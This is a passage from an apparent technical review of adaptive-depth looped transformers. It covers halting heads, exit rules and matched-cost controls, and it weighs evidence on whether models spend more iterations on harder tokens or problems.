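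The models differ in when the decider sets the number of iterations. In ANIRA-E, the early version, it uses the token's state after the first layer to assign a probability to each possible number of iterations, and the trained model runs the most probable number. In ANIRA-O, the online version, after each iteration the decider outputs a probability of stopping, and the token stops once the accumulated probability reaches one half. The online version could match any choice the early version makes, and it can also use results from the loop that are not yet available when the early version decides.

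Both versions minimise

cross-entropy + γ · average of KL(qᵢ ‖ p), with p(d) proportional to b⁻ᵈ,

where qᵢ is the decider's distribution over depths for token i and p is a fixed distribution that favours small depths when b is greater than 1. The second term can be expanded as

KL(qᵢ ‖ p) = −H(qᵢ) + (ln b) · E[d] + constant.

The loss penalizes the expected number of iterations, E[d], and rewards a spread-out distribution through the entropy H. Using one more iteration on every token adds γ ln b to the loss, which is 0.022 with the MANO settings and 0.069 with the BREVO settings.

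An idealised case shows what this loss encourages. If the decider could choose a token's distribution freely, and only that token's own loss ℓ(d) mattered, the best choice would be

q(d) proportional to b⁻ᵈ · e^(−ℓ(d)/γ).

A token that gains nothing from depth then keeps the distribution p, so its expected depth is 1.9 with b = 2 and at most six iterations. If a token's loss falls sharply after the fourth iteration, most of its probability moves to four or more iterations. The objective therefore rewards depth where it reduces the loss, as a good allocator should.

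### Depth rises with the size of the problem

Moosa and colleagues trained the models on MANO expressions with 3 to 16 operations and on BREVO graphs with 3 to 30 items. The decider was trained without difficulty labels. In both the early and online versions, average depth at the answer tokens rose with the number of operations and the number of items. Accuracy was 94.3 percent on MANO and 100 percent on BREVO. The online version reached the same accuracy as the early one with fewer iterations. Depth also rose with K on DEPO, and generally with input size on CLRS-Text.

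During training, the models learned easy problems before hard ones. Their depth rose at first, often to near the maximum. Once accuracy was high, depth fell while accuracy stayed high, as expected when each iteration is penalized.

MANO gives the clearest result because the answer is one token. In BREVO and sorting, the answer grows with the problem, so the model can spread the work of a larger problem over more tokens. The experimenter sets the difficulty of the whole problem, but depth is measured for each token. On sorting, the average depth stayed between about 2.4 and 3 iterations for lists of 4 to 36 numbers.

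LANO gives a measure for each token. Moosa and colleagues ran a parser on strings the models generated and computed rank correlations with the expected depth.

| Measure of the parser's work at a token | ANIRA-E | ANIRA-O |
|---|---|---|
| Parse-space expansion: unfinished phrases still waiting for a second half | +0.666 | +0.456 |
| Parse convergence: phrases that end at this token | −0.264 | −0.111 |
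| Additions | +0.618 | +0.463 |
| Multiplications | +0.645 | +0.490 |

The correlations all have the signs we would expect if models use more depth where the grammar leaves more possibilities open. A correlation of 0.666 means that the two rankings share about 44 percent of their variance, and a correlation of 0.456 means that they share about 21 percent.

The LANO models were also trained with b = 1, which makes ln b zero and removes the penalty for depth. Only the reward for a spread-out distribution over depths remains, so in the idealised case a token that gains nothing from further iterations would have an expected depth of 3.5 out of 6. The correlations are therefore evidence that the models favour deeper iterations at ambiguous points, but not that they learned to use fewer iterations at easy ones. The number of unfinished phrases may also grow as the string gets longer, because they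 can start at any earlier position, and the reported correlations do not adjust for a token's position.

### What the two versions respond to

Larger BREVO graphs have longer descriptions, so Moosa and colleagues looked for what predicts depth among graphs of the same size. They fitted a regression to the expected depth of each answer token, with a separate constant for each N. Each answer token names one item, and the features describe that item's place in the graph or in a search that starts from the queried item. The table gives each feature's coefficient and, in brackets, the percentage points of explained variance lost when that feature is removed.

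| Feature of the item | ANIRA-E | ANIRA-O |
|---|---|---|
| Number of other answer items that depend on it directly ("hub structure") | +0.134 (3.5) | +0.168 (2.9) |
| How many links below the queried item the search found it | −0.005 (under 0.5) | +0.302 (5.1) |
| Number of items ready to list next | +0.047 (0.6) | +0.171 (3.6) |
| Number of items that become ready once it is listed | −0.079 (0.5) | −0.286 (3.7) |

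Once graph size is fixed, hub structure is the only one of these features that has much effect on the early version. Hub structure also affects the online version, with a slightly larger coefficient, but the online version mostly follows the progress of the search. Moosa and colleagues conclude that the early version relies on statistical links between a graph's structure and its difficulty, while the online version comes closer to tracking the algorithm.

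Graph size matters far more to the early version than to the online version. In a simpler regression that treats size as a number, leaving it out lowers explained variance by 28 points for ANIRA-E and 5 for ANIRA-O. The early version's depth therefore depends largely on graph size, which a model could estimate from the length of the input. The evidence is correlational even for the online version, and the features do not include the token's place in the answer, which changes as the search proceeds.

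### Solving the problem while reading the question

A model does not have to wait for the end of a MANO expression to begin. Moosa and colleagues examined how many iterations ANIRA-E ran on each token of the question and fitted a formula based on what a left-to-right parser would know at that point. Operators that begin the second operand of an unfinished operation received the most iterations:

iterations ≈ 4.088 + 0.625 s + 0.261 d,

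where s is the number of operations in the part of the expression just completed, and d is the number of operators still waiting for an operand. For the expression solved above, the whole formula, which has separate cases for the other kinds of token, gives:

| Token | + | × | 7 | 9 | − | 4 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted iterations | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

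The minus sign comes right after the model has read everything it needs to compute 7 × 9. The extra depth there, which grows with the size of the completed part, suggests that the model works out that part before moving on. The formula explains about 63 percent of the variance, and the analysis covers only expressions the model answered correctly.

This is unusually direct evidence of computation for later tokens. The prediction loss covered only the answer, while the penalty for depth covered every token, so iterations at the minus sign could lower the loss only by helping with the answer. They were unrelated to how hard the minus sign was to predict, and they did not serve to predict the 4 that follows it. Depth at the answer token therefore understates the computation behind the answer. A comparison of each question token's own difficulty with its depth would show little relationship,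 even though the model allocated its iterations sensibly.

### More depth on unseen sizes, but wrong answers

A model that runs more iterations because it has learned a general procedure should also be able to solve problems of sizes it has never seen. The ANIRA models' accuracy fell sharply at input sizes missing from the CLRS-Text training set, even at sizes between two that they had trained on, though they still ran more iterations on larger inputs. Moosa and colleagues conclude that the models learn solutions specific to each size.

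Models trained on MANO expressions of at most 16 operations were tested on expressions of up to 30. Accuracy fell steeply beyond 16 operations for both ANIRA versions, a looped model with a fixed number of iterations, and an ordinary transformer. It fell more slowly for the online version of ANIRA than for the others, but was still low on the longest expressions. The models without adaptive depth failed too, so choosing a depth did not cause the problem, but it did not solve it.

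Allen-Zhu avoids tests on longer inputs because the results depend heavily on the random seed and the order of the training data. Failures on longer inputs may also come from parts of the model other than the loop, such as how it represents positions. In addition problems, however, adaptive depth did increase with length. Ibrahimli, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *Adaptive Recurrence as Algorithmic Time for Length Generalization in Addition*, trained small one-layer looped models with a halting head to add two numbers, without any information about positions. They wrote the digits in reverse, so that 23 + 18 = 41 became 32+81=14 and the model produced the units first. Models trained on numbers of up to 10, 20 and 40 digits were more than 99 percent accurate up to 13, 34 and 72 digits, respectively. The number of iterations grew with the length of the answer, including at lengths beyond training.

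Ibrahimli and colleagues also trained a model that always ran 40 iterations. It learned the training lengths but did much worse on longer numbers, and they infer that halting helps the model to generalise. But they ran this comparison only once. Unlike the halting models, the fixed model had no halting head and did not train on its predictions at intermediate iterations, and either difference might explain the gap.

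Reading the answer out after each iteration showed that later digits became correct at later iterations, much as they would for a person working from right to left. The arithmetic doesn't require this, because a model that has written the previous digit can infer the carry from that digit and the two digits above it. If those two were 4 and 5, there is a carry if the model wrote 0 and none if it wrote 9. Every digit would then need about the same number of steps. But a model without position information may have to find the matching digits by counting along both numbers, which takes longer for later digits. The number of iterations may therefore reflect the method the model has learned more than the difficulty of the sum.

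### Harder word problems without more depth

Moosa and colleagues then tried both kinds of decider on ordinary language. They added them to a Llama model that other researchers had converted to loop eight times, and trained the model on about 5 billion tokens of mathematical text. They tested it on GSM-Symbolic, which generates school mathematics questions from templates and has harder versions with one or two extra clauses.

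| Version | Accuracy, 8 fixed iterations | Accuracy, ANIRA-E | Iterations, ANIRA-E | Accuracy, ANIRA-O | Iterations, ANIRA-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.3% | 45.7% | 6.06 | 43.7% | 4.11 |
| One extra clause | 23.5% | 24.1% | 6.00 | 23.0% | 4.11 |
| Two extra clauses | 5.8% | 5.8% | 5.98 | 5.1% | 4.00 |

Neither version ran more iterations on harder questions. Both averaged well below eight iterations, so a limit on depth cannot be the reason. On their conference poster, Moosa and colleagues conclude that their models save computation but that "allocation is not correlated with task complexity". In the paper, they claim only that allocation does not seem to follow a simple notion of task complexity.

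The hardest version is weak evidence about whether the models can recognise difficulty, because they got about 19 out of 20 questions wrong. If eight iterations are not enough to solve a question and a ninth would not help, a decider that is penalised for each iteration has no reason to continue. The step from the standard questions to those with one extra clause is more informative, since the models still solved almost a quarter of the harder set. But even there, extra iterations seem to have helped little. The online model ran about half as many as the fixed model and lost less than three points of accuracy on any version of the questions.

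Other looped models may also gain little from extra iterations. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) gave the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro model short programs in which each line depends on the one before. By the paper's measure, the model could follow chains of 1.6 lines after two iterations, 2.3 after three and 2.2 after five. Accuracy on four-line chains stayed within ten points of chance through ten iterations. A perfect allocator would therefore not have needed to give the model more iterations on a four-line chain than on a three-line one.

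Like the studies of ordinary transformers, this test averages over whole answers, in which most tokens are easy. If the model writes out its working, an extra clause may only add another line about as difficult as the others, so the harder question takes more tokens but no more depth per token. The null result is therefore evidence against the idea that average depth measures how hard a question is, but it doesn't rule out extra depth at the few tokens where a solution is decided. Researchers could test for this by comparing depth at the tokens that complete a calculation, using only questions that the model answers correctly.

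A decider can still improve accuracy on word problems. The model in *RecurTrace* (2026) reads the whole prompt and decides once per question when to stop. It answered 1,366 of 2,400 MathQA questions correctly, compared with 1,313 for the best fixed depth with the same average number of iterations. This gain of 2.2 percentage points suggests that the prompt contains some information about how long to compute, but the questions that benefit from more iterations are not necessarily the ones people find hard.

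### Separating the states from the stopping rule

PonderNet-style training weights the loss at each iteration by the gate's probabilities, so the gate affects the model's intermediate predictions as well as when the model stops. A model that allocates computation badly may therefore have a poor gate or poor intermediate states.

In *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò separated the two by training models without a gate. They minimised

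Σ πₜ ℓₜ,

where ℓₜ is the loss after iteration t and the weights πₜ are the same for every input. In their best setting, the weights for the six iterations were about 0.30, 0.21, 0.15, 0.10, 0.07 and 0.17. This trains the model to give a good answer early but does not tell it to treat any expression differently. After training, the researchers added simple exit rules, such as stopping when the gap between the two highest scores (the margin) is large enough. They chose the thresholds on one set of expressions and tested on another.

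The experiments used MANO expressions with up to ten operations and included models trained with learned gates. The table gives the average number of iterations needed to reach each level of accuracy, with the prior distribution for the gates set to the same weights.

| Training and exit rule | 95% accuracy | 98% accuracy | 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, same depth for all | 2.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
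| Fixed weights, margin rule | 1.38 | 1.50 | 1.55 |
| Learned gate, linear | 2.80 | Not reached | Not reached |
| Learned gate, two layers | 3.58 | Not reached | Not reached |

The margin rule far outperformed the learned gates, even though the researchers had tuned the strength of the gates' regularisation. It also outperformed running every expression to the same depth, which shows that the model solved some expressions sooner than others.

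In the models with fixed weights, predictions stayed uncertain for longer on harder expressions. The rank correlation between the number of operations and the entropy of the prediction was 0.98, averaged over iterations and three training runs. A correlation this high was almost certainly computed from averages over expressions with the same number of operations, so it does not show how well entropy separates individual expressions. The change in the internal state between iterations was a weaker guide to difficulty, with a correlation of 0.69 that varied a lot between runs. A rule that waits for the state to stop changing would therefore be less reliable here than one based on confidence.

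The learned gates also gave harder expressions later exits, even in a model that was worse at the task. The states at those exits were often wrong. In one model with a gate, even the last of the six iterations was right on only 76 percent of test expressions, compared with 100 percent for a model with fixed weights. New gates fitted to the frozen models worked well on the model trained with fixed weights but did not fix the errors of the one trained with a gate.

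Simple rules had a much smaller advantage on Ouro, whose released models already have a trained gate. The researchers compared that gate with the best of several simple rules on six multiple-choice benchmarks and two model sizes. The gate was more accurate in six of the twelve comparisons, the simple rule in five, and they tied in one. The simple rule used fewer iterations in seven, but most of the differences were small and came from single runs, so neither was clearly better on Ouro. These comparisons also don't show whether depth follows difficulty, because nobody set the number of steps in the questions.

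### Difficulty or length

In most of these tests, harder problems are also longer, so a model could track difficulty by measuring length. Allen-Zhu's original MANO makes this easier because a special token before each expression gives the number of operations in it. A decider could learn to choose a depth from that token without assessing the expression. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* omits the token for that reason. Moosa and colleagues do not say whether their version includes it.

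Even with the label token removed, an expression's length still indicates its difficulty. An expression with L operations always has L operators and L + 1 operands, or 2L + 1 tokens, so the position of its last token determines L. The longer uncertainty on harder expressions could therefore still be a response to length. The same applies to that paper's parity test, which used the number of bits as its measure of difficulty.

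| Test | What varies | What could explain the depth besides difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| MANO, with or without the length token | Number of operations | Number of tokens |
| BREVO, graph size held fixed | An item's place in the graph and the search | The token's place in the answer |
| DEPO | Number of places to move along the ring | A token in the question that states this number |
| LANO | Ambiguity at each token | Position in the string |
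| Addition | Number of digits | Work needed to find the matching digits |

DEPO is the only one of these tasks whose main difficulty setting, K, doesn't change the input length. The list of links is the same whether the question asks for the first item along the ring or the fourth. Depth still rose with K in both ANIRA versions. The question states K, so the decider could have learned to run a matching number of iterations, though every solver has to read K to answer the question. Forcing an exit after each iteration would show whether the model needs the extra iterations to find the fourth item or could have stopped earlier.

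MANO could provide a test with neither clue, because expressions of equal length can differ in how many steps have to run in sequence. A balanced expression with seven operations needs three rounds if the network works in parallel, running four operations, then two, then one. An expression in which every operation needs the result of the previous one takes seven. Both have 15 tokens. Multiplying by zero would give an even larger contrast, because × 0 followed by a long expression equals 0 whatever that expression contains. If expressions of equal length differed in depth at the answer token, length could not be the reason. The published results group expressions by the number of operations, which mixes these cases.

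Adding irrelevant steps is another way to separate a problem's length from its difficulty. *SanSi* (2026) tests a looped model on chains of people who each say whether another is lying, and on objects that change hands. Every problem with k necessary steps also contains k irrelevant ones. On the liar chains, the model stayed at least 75 percent accurate up to 3 steps with one iteration, 6 with two and 11 with four. Each test used the same number of iterations for every problem, so the results show that longer chains need more iterations, but not that the model adjusts the number itself. Total length also still doubles when k doubles, so it remains a clue to difficulty. Keeping the total at, say, twelve steps and varying how many are necessary would remove that clue.

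Le and colleagues describe an experiment by Kohli and colleagues that varies the number of hops in a question and the number of iterations independently. This design measures how many iterations each problem requires before any mechanism for choosing that number is tested.

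## Whether giving extra computation to particular tokens improves predictions

The ANIRA models ran more iterations on larger problems, but a model can do that without predicting any better. To learn whether the choice of tokens helps, researchers have to compare a model that stops tokens at different depths with one that distributes the same total computation differently. Otherwise, a model may seem good at choosing tokens when it is only depth-robust, meaning that it predicts nearly as well with fewer iterations. For example, if its predictions are nearly as good after three iterations as after eight, almost any rule that stops tokens after about three will seem to save five iterations without making predictions worse.

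### Two controls with the same average depth

Suppose a looped model has these losses, in nats, on two tokens.

| | After 2 iterations | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy token | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Hard token | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Average | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

An exit rule runs two iterations on the easy token and four on the hard one, for an average depth of 3 and an average loss of 0.9. The uniform-depth control runs three iterations on both tokens, for an average loss of 1.2. The shuffled-depth control randomly assigns the rule's two depths to the tokens. Half the time the easy token gets four iterations and the average loss is 1.6. The other half of the time the assignment matches the rule's and the loss is 0.9, so the average over many shuffles is 1.25. The rule therefore lowers the average loss by 0.3 nats compared with uniform depth and by 0.35 nats compared with shuffled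 depth.

More generally, let π(d) be the share of tokens that the rule stops at depth d, L(d) the average loss of all tokens at that depth, and d̄ the average depth. If a token's loss doesn't depend on how long other tokens run, the two controls have these losses:

uniform: L(d̄)

shuffled: Σ π(d) L(d)

Shuffled depths give a loss at least as high as uniform depth whenever each iteration lowers the average loss by less than the one before. A rule that chooses depths slightly better than chance can therefore beat its shuffled version and still lose to uniform depth. An engineer deciding whether to build an exit rule needs the uniform-depth control, because the simple alternative is to run every token for three iterations. The shuffled-depth control is better for testing whether the chosen depths carry any information about the tokens.

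### Predicted, realised and paid iterations

Both controls need to know how many iterations the tokens really ran, and papers often report a different number. Wu and colleagues, who work at Apple, trained looped models with 140 million to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, on two collections of text and with three random seeds for most configurations. Each model could run up to eight iterations per token and had a halting head of the PonderNet type. The researchers distinguish three counts:

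- Predicted iterations are the average implied by the head's probabilities, Σ t·pₜ, where pₜ is the probability of stopping at iteration t.
- Realised iterations are the ones a token has run when the exit rule stops it.
- Paid iterations are the ones a whole batch runs, which is as many as its deepest token needs.

The standard exit rule stops a token once its stopping probabilities add up to a threshold, such as 90 percent. In the researchers' example, a token has a 33 percent probability of stopping at the first iteration and an 18 percent probability of stopping at the eighth and last. Its average under these probabilities is 3.7 iterations, but they add up to only 82 percent after seven, so the token runs all eight. With a 90 percent threshold, any token with more than 10 percent of its probability on the last iteration runs every iteration, however low its average.

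Most tokens in the models trained with a "mixture" loss behaved like this one. The table compares these models with models trained with a "per-step" loss. The exit threshold was 90 percent for the mixture models and 30 percent for the per-step models.

| Training loss and model size | Predicted | Realised | Paid, 32 sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture, 140 million | 3.81 | 7.86 | Not measured |
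| Mixture, 370 million | 3.74 | 7.76 | 8.0 |
| Mixture, 770 million | 3.63 | 7.67 | Not measured |
| Mixture, 1.3 billion | 3.61 | 7.61 | Not measured |
| Per-step, 140 million | 4.33 | 3.11 | 4.71 |
| Per-step, 370 million | 4.07 | 2.83 | 4.40 |
| Per-step, 770 million | 4.00 | 2.75 | 4.37 |

The mixture heads predicted fewer than four iterations, but their tokens ran for 7.6 to 7.9 iterations. The training penalty for late stopping doesn't explain this, because a head that copied the distribution favoured by the penalty would have reached 90 percent at the sixth iteration.

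### Two ways to train a model that stops early

The sampled-depth baseline has no halting head and was trained with a random number of iterations, so it can run at any fixed depth. Lowering the threshold to 50 percent brought the smallest mixture model down to three realised iterations, but its loss was then 0.21 bits per byte worse than the baseline's at the same depth. That gap is nearly as large as the 0.24 between the smallest and largest models.

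Wu and colleagues trace the failure to the training loss. The mixture loss, like ACT's averaging, blends the states from all iterations into one,

h̄ = Σ pₜ hₜ,

and scores only the prediction made from h̄. A token that stops early can't use this blend, because part of it comes from iterations that the token never runs. To check that this was the cause, the researchers ran all eight iterations and read the prediction from the last state alone. The mixture models became 0.17 to 0.20 bits per byte worse. The per-step loss, which PonderNet introduced, scores the prediction after each iteration separately and weights it by pₜ. Models trained with it lost nothing in the same test.

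The per-step loss worked only with a strong penalty for late stopping. With a weak penalty, the 370-million-parameter model still ran tokens for more than six iterations, even when the rule stopped them at a running total of 5 percent. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the self-reinforcement described earlier, in which training mostly improves the iterations the head already favours. A penalty ten times as strong made the early iterations usable. The models then stopped after about three iterations and beat the sampled-depth baseline at the same realised depth by 0.020 to 0.025 bits per byte.

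### How much of the lead came from allocation

In the smallest per-step model, shuffling the chosen depths among tokens raised the loss by 0.0083 bits per byte, from 1.2202 to 1.2285. The increase appeared with all three seeds and varied by less than 0.0001 over twenty shuffles, so the chosen depths did carry information. It is about two-fifths of the model's 0.0205 lead over the baseline, and depth-robustness accounts for the larger part. Compared with the uniform-depth control on the same weights, allocation lowered the loss by only 0.0048. The remaining 0.0035 is the loss added by spreading depths over tokens at random instead of uniformly, as in the two-token example.

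The split also depends on how the baseline was trained. Its training depth averaged eight iterations, and only about 4 percent of its training sequences ran for three or fewer, the depths used in the comparison. Wu and colleagues retrained it with an average depth of four, which raised that share to about 43 percent. The table splits the lead, in bits per byte, using the uniform-depth control.

| | Original baseline | Retrained baseline |
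|---|---|---|
| Lead of the per-step model | 0.0205 | 0.0064 |
| Due to allocation | 0.0048 | 0.0048 |
| Due to depth-robustness | 0.0157 | 0.0016 |

Allocation's share of the lead rose from 23 to 75 percent, although the exit rule and the model it ran on were unchanged. The remaining contribution of depth-robustness was about the size of the noise between seeds. Shuffling the depths worsened predictions by 0.0083, which is more than the whole remaining lead, so with shuffled depths the per-step model would probably have been slightly worse than the retrained baseline.

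The absolute value of allocation is a steadier measure than its share, and it is small, at 2 to 3.5 percent of the gap between the smallest and largest models, depending on the control. Wu and colleagues also found that the per-step model did not beat a model trained to run every token for about three iterations. This comparison may understate the benefit of allocation elsewhere, because these models lose little at three iterations, which leaves an exit rule little loss to recover.

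### Which tokens got more iterations

Wu and colleagues sorted tokens by their loss after all eight iterations and compared the number of iterations each group ran with the possible reduction in its loss. These figures are for the smallest per-step model.

| Tokens by final loss | Iterations run | Fall in loss from one iteration to eight (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest fifth | 2.28 | 0.06 |
| Second fifth | 3.08 | 0.29 |
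| Middle fifth | 3.33 | 0.34 |
| Fourth fifth | 3.40 | 0.24 |
| Hardest fifth | 3.48 | 0.12 |

The hardest tokens ran the most iterations but gained only about a third as much from depth as the middle group. Across the three model sizes, a token's depth had a rank correlation of 0.48 to 0.56 with its final loss, but only 0.21 to 0.23 with its gain from depth, the quantity that should guide allocation. The rule probably passed the shuffle test mainly because it stopped early on the easiest fifth of tokens, which further iterations hardly helped.

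A shuffle test shows that the chosen depths are related to how much computation changes the tokens' losses, but it can't show that difficulty explains the relation. Rare tokens also got more iterations than frequent ones in the same model, 3.34 against 3.08 on average. A rule that used a frequency list to give rare tokens one more iteration could beat its shuffled version without measuring how hard any token was in its context. A rule could also rank every token correctly by surprisal and gain nothing over its shuffled version. This could happen on a text made of random codes and stock phrases, because extra iterations help neither kind of token.

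### Ouro's exit gate

Choosing which tokens got more computation helped much more in Ouro, whose released model has a trained exit gate and runs up to four iterations. Wu and colleagues set the exit threshold of the 2.6-billion-parameter version very low, so that tokens stopped after 2.44 iterations on average. They compared this with a baseline of the same average depth that gave 55.5 percent of tokens two iterations and the rest three, without regard to the token. The gate's choices lowered the loss by 0.30 bits per byte relative to that baseline. The gain was larger in Ouro because its loss falls steeply with depth, from 2.49 bits per byte after one iteration to 1.76, 1.33 and 1.25 after two, three and four.

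The loss per token, in nats, shows how well the gate's choices matched the gain.

| Gate stopped the token at | Share of tokens | Loss after 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iteration 1 | 18.5% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Iteration 2 | 30.6% | 4.02 | 2.35 | 2.31 | 2.30 |
| Iteration 3 | 38.8% | 7.21 | 4.94 | 3.38 | 3.33 |
| Iteration 4 | 12.1% | 8.34 | 7.40 | 5.08 | 3.94 |

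In Ouro, for tokens that ran more than one iteration, the last iteration lowered the loss by 1.1 to 1.7 nats, and the next one would have lowered it by less than 0.05. This is the best evidence so far that a language model can place computation where it helps. Ouro may do this partly because its gate was trained in a second stage on how much an extra iteration improves the loss, which is close to the quantity needed to decide where to spend computation.

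But the table doesn't establish that the tokens in the last row needed four iterations. The gate's probabilities also weight Ouro's training losses, so the model may finish a token at the third iteration partly because the gate tends to stop it there. After one iteration, the tokens the gate stopped at four had a loss of 8.3 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 4,000 for the right token. A loss that high suggests training never made those early states usable for prediction. Such a steep loss curve makes varying the number of iterations by token look valuable compared with running every token for two or three, but a model trained to run for only two or three iterations might do much better with that many.

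### Stopping when the prediction stops changing

In *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, Joe Logan, an independent researcher, instead trained a 57-million-parameter model with no halting component. The model's depth varied randomly during training, averaging eight iterations. Logan used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much each token's prediction changed from one iteration to the next. The average change fell from 0.39 nats at the second iteration to 0.0000085 at the sixteenth.

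Tokens converged at different iterations. The share whose prediction was still changing by more than 0.001 nats was 73 percent at the sixth iteration, 33 percent at the seventh, 10 percent at the eighth and 0.1 percent at the sixteenth. Logan puts the median token's convergence at about the sixth iteration, but by these figures it is the seventh. With an exit rule based on this change, whitespace stopped first, after 3.58 iterations on average, and words stopped last. This order fits with predictable tokens needing less computation, but the averages differ by less than one iteration, and the place of numerals in the order changed with the type of text, as described earlier.

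The exit rule works like Huginn's and needs no training. Logan compared it with uniform depth and with a trained router, a linear classifier that predicts from a token's state whether the model's top prediction for the next token will still change. The table gives each method's loss in nats at the same average depth.

| Average iterations | Convergence rule | Same depth for every token | Trained router |
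|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.231 | 3.272 | 3.385 |
| 4 | 3.201 | 3.203 | 3.313 |
| 5 | 3.192 | 3.199 | 3.268 |
| 6 | 3.190 | 3.196 | 3.236 |
| 7 | 3.189 | 3.192 | 3.210 |

Running every token for eight iterations gave a loss of 3.189. Logan reports that the convergence rule reached this loss at an average of 4.94 iterations, a cut of 38 percent, while the router needed 7.99. In the table, the rule's loss at an average of five iterations is still 0.003 higher, so Logan must be allowing a small tolerance. Running every token for five iterations also cuts depth by 38 percent and raises the loss by only 0.010, so most of the saving comes from the model's robustness to fewer iterations. The rule clearly beat uniform depth at an average of three iterations, by 0.041 nats, but its advantage was at most 0.007 nats from four iterations on.

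The router did worse than uniform depth everywhere. Logan concludes that measuring convergence directly works better than learning to predict it, but he tested only one simple kind of router. He trained it to predict whether the top token would change, but scored the methods on the whole distribution. The convergence rule also has an advantage over a predictor because its decision can use the result of another iteration.

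These results come from one small model, one training seed and one author. Logan didn't shuffle the depths, so it is unclear how much information they carry. During these tests, the model computed every iteration for every token and ignored those after the stopping point, so the rule saved no time. The iteration at which tokens converge may depend more on training than on the tokens. Average loss stopped improving at about four iterations in a smaller model trained with an average of four, and at about eight in the main model, trained with an average of eight, though the two were also trained on different texts.

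### Other comparisons at matched cost

Results are similarly mixed when one stopping decision covers a whole question. Pagadala (2026), in *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?*, tested this with the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro on multiple-choice questions. For each benchmark, he chose the settings that saved the most iterations on development questions while lowering accuracy by at most one percentage point, with an allowance for sampling error. He then ran those settings once on new questions. The table gives the share of iterations saved.

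| Benchmark | Same depth for all questions | Ouro's gate | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25.0% | 26.2% | 27.9% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0% | 13.6% | 15.7% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0% | 16.1% | 28.2% |

On HellaSwag, adaptive stopping saved hardly more than always stopping at the third iteration. On the other two benchmarks it seems far better, but the comparison is coarse because a single depth for all questions can save only 0, 25, 50 or 75 percent. If stopping every question at the third iteration lowered accuracy by two points, stopping a random half of them there would save 12.5 percent and lower accuracy by one point. Pagadala doesn't report results for such a mixture. He also found that the probe saved more than the gate when settings were chosen with the allowance for sampling error, but less without it.

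Sivasankar (2026), in *Does Depth Survive Composition, and Can a Router Use It?*, compared choosing a depth at each step with mixtures of fixed depths, though not in a language model. The networks predict how a compressed description of a simulated robot's state will change after an action. They have twelve blocks, with an exit after every second one, and they use each prediction as input to the next, as a language model does with its own text. On all nine tasks, an oracle that saw the true outcome and picked the best exit at each step had 10 to 37 percent lower error than the best mixture of fixed depths. Choosing well could therefore reduce error, although part of the oracle's advantage is luck, because it picks whichever of six predictions happened to be closest to the true outcome.

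None of the trained routers achieved that gain. One learned to predict the size of the full network's error, which is a reasonable definition of difficulty. Its predictions followed that error, with rank correlations of 0.12 to 0.67, but its results stayed within 5 percent of those of the fixed-depth mixtures. On the three tasks where a shallower exit did best on average, its score was almost unrelated to how much the deepest exit improved on the shallowest (−0.07 to 0.10). This may be because a step that is hard for the whole network is just as hard for the first two blocks.

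Another router, trained to predict the error at each exit, beat the fixed-depth mixtures by up to 12 percent, but it did no better than a schedule that set the depth from the step number alone. Sivasankar found no sign that the router had learned which states needed more depth. Such a router would probably still pass a shuffle test, because shuffling would destroy the timing.

Comparisons between separately trained models are harder to interpret. Le and colleagues cite a result from the Mixture-of-Recursions study, in which a model that could apply its shared block twice had a loss of 2.775 when a router chose which tokens got the second pass and 2.808 when every token got both. The routed model also used about a quarter less computation. But the router changed how the model trained and what later tokens could attend to, and the comparison doesn't separate those effects from the effect of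 choosing which tokens got more computation.

*Adaptive Computation Depth via Learned Token Routing in Transformers* describes its gates as "difficulty-proportional". Its gated model had a 0.7 percent lower loss than an early-exit model when both used about 73 percent of the later layers' computation. However, the early-exit model was trained with a loss at every layer, and the study has no uniform-depth or shuffled-depth control. Applying each layer's average gate value to every character would be a simple test of the claim.

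### The cost of waiting for the deepest token

All the gains so far are measured in iterations per token, but when a server generates many texts at once, each batch takes as long as its deepest token. If 5 percent of tokens need all eight iterations, independently of the others in their batch, 81 percent of batches of 32 will contain at least one such token.

Wu and colleagues' per-step models realised an average of three iterations per token but used the computation of 4.4 to 4.7. The sampled-depth baseline predicts better with more iterations, so the fair comparison is at 4.4 to 4.7. At that depth, the per-step models' lead fell from about 0.02 bits per byte to 0.0004 in the smallest model, 0.0010 in the next and 0.0030 in the largest, and only the last is clearly more than noise. The time saved was also smaller than the realised average implies. With 32 sequences, the 370-million-parameter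 model ran about 1.6 times as fast as it did at eight iterations, whereas it would have run 2.3 times as fast if every token had used the realised average. When it read a 2,048-token prompt in one pass, the speedup was 1.2 times instead of 2.0, because some token in a long prompt nearly always uses many iterations.

Ouro's much larger gain from allocation shrank in the same way. With 32 tokens per batch, its lead over running every token to the depth actually computed fell from 0.30 to 0.012 bits per byte. With 2,048 tokens, allocation was 0.016 bits per byte worse. Ouro's released code saves no computation, because it runs all four iterations before selecting which one's output to use.

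Generating one text at a time avoids the wait, but stopped tokens again leave a gap for later tokens at the deeper iterations. When Wu and colleagues left the gap empty, the per-step models did 0.028 to 0.043 bits per byte worse than the baseline. When they filled it with what the token had left at its last iteration, the models still did 0.019 to 0.022 bits per byte better than the baseline.

Another remedy is to give a stopped token's place in the batch to a token from a different text, which works in looped models because every iteration uses the same weights. Le and colleagues report that this multiplied throughput by 1.32 to 1.53 on Ouro and by 1.30 to 1.37 on Huginn, compared with running every token to full depth. Their tests replayed exit decisions recorded beforehand, so the results exclude the time needed to make those decisions. Wu and colleagues add that refilling the batch does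 not change when a token stops, so the saving is limited by the number of iterations tokens actually run.

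## How to test a claim that computation follows difficulty

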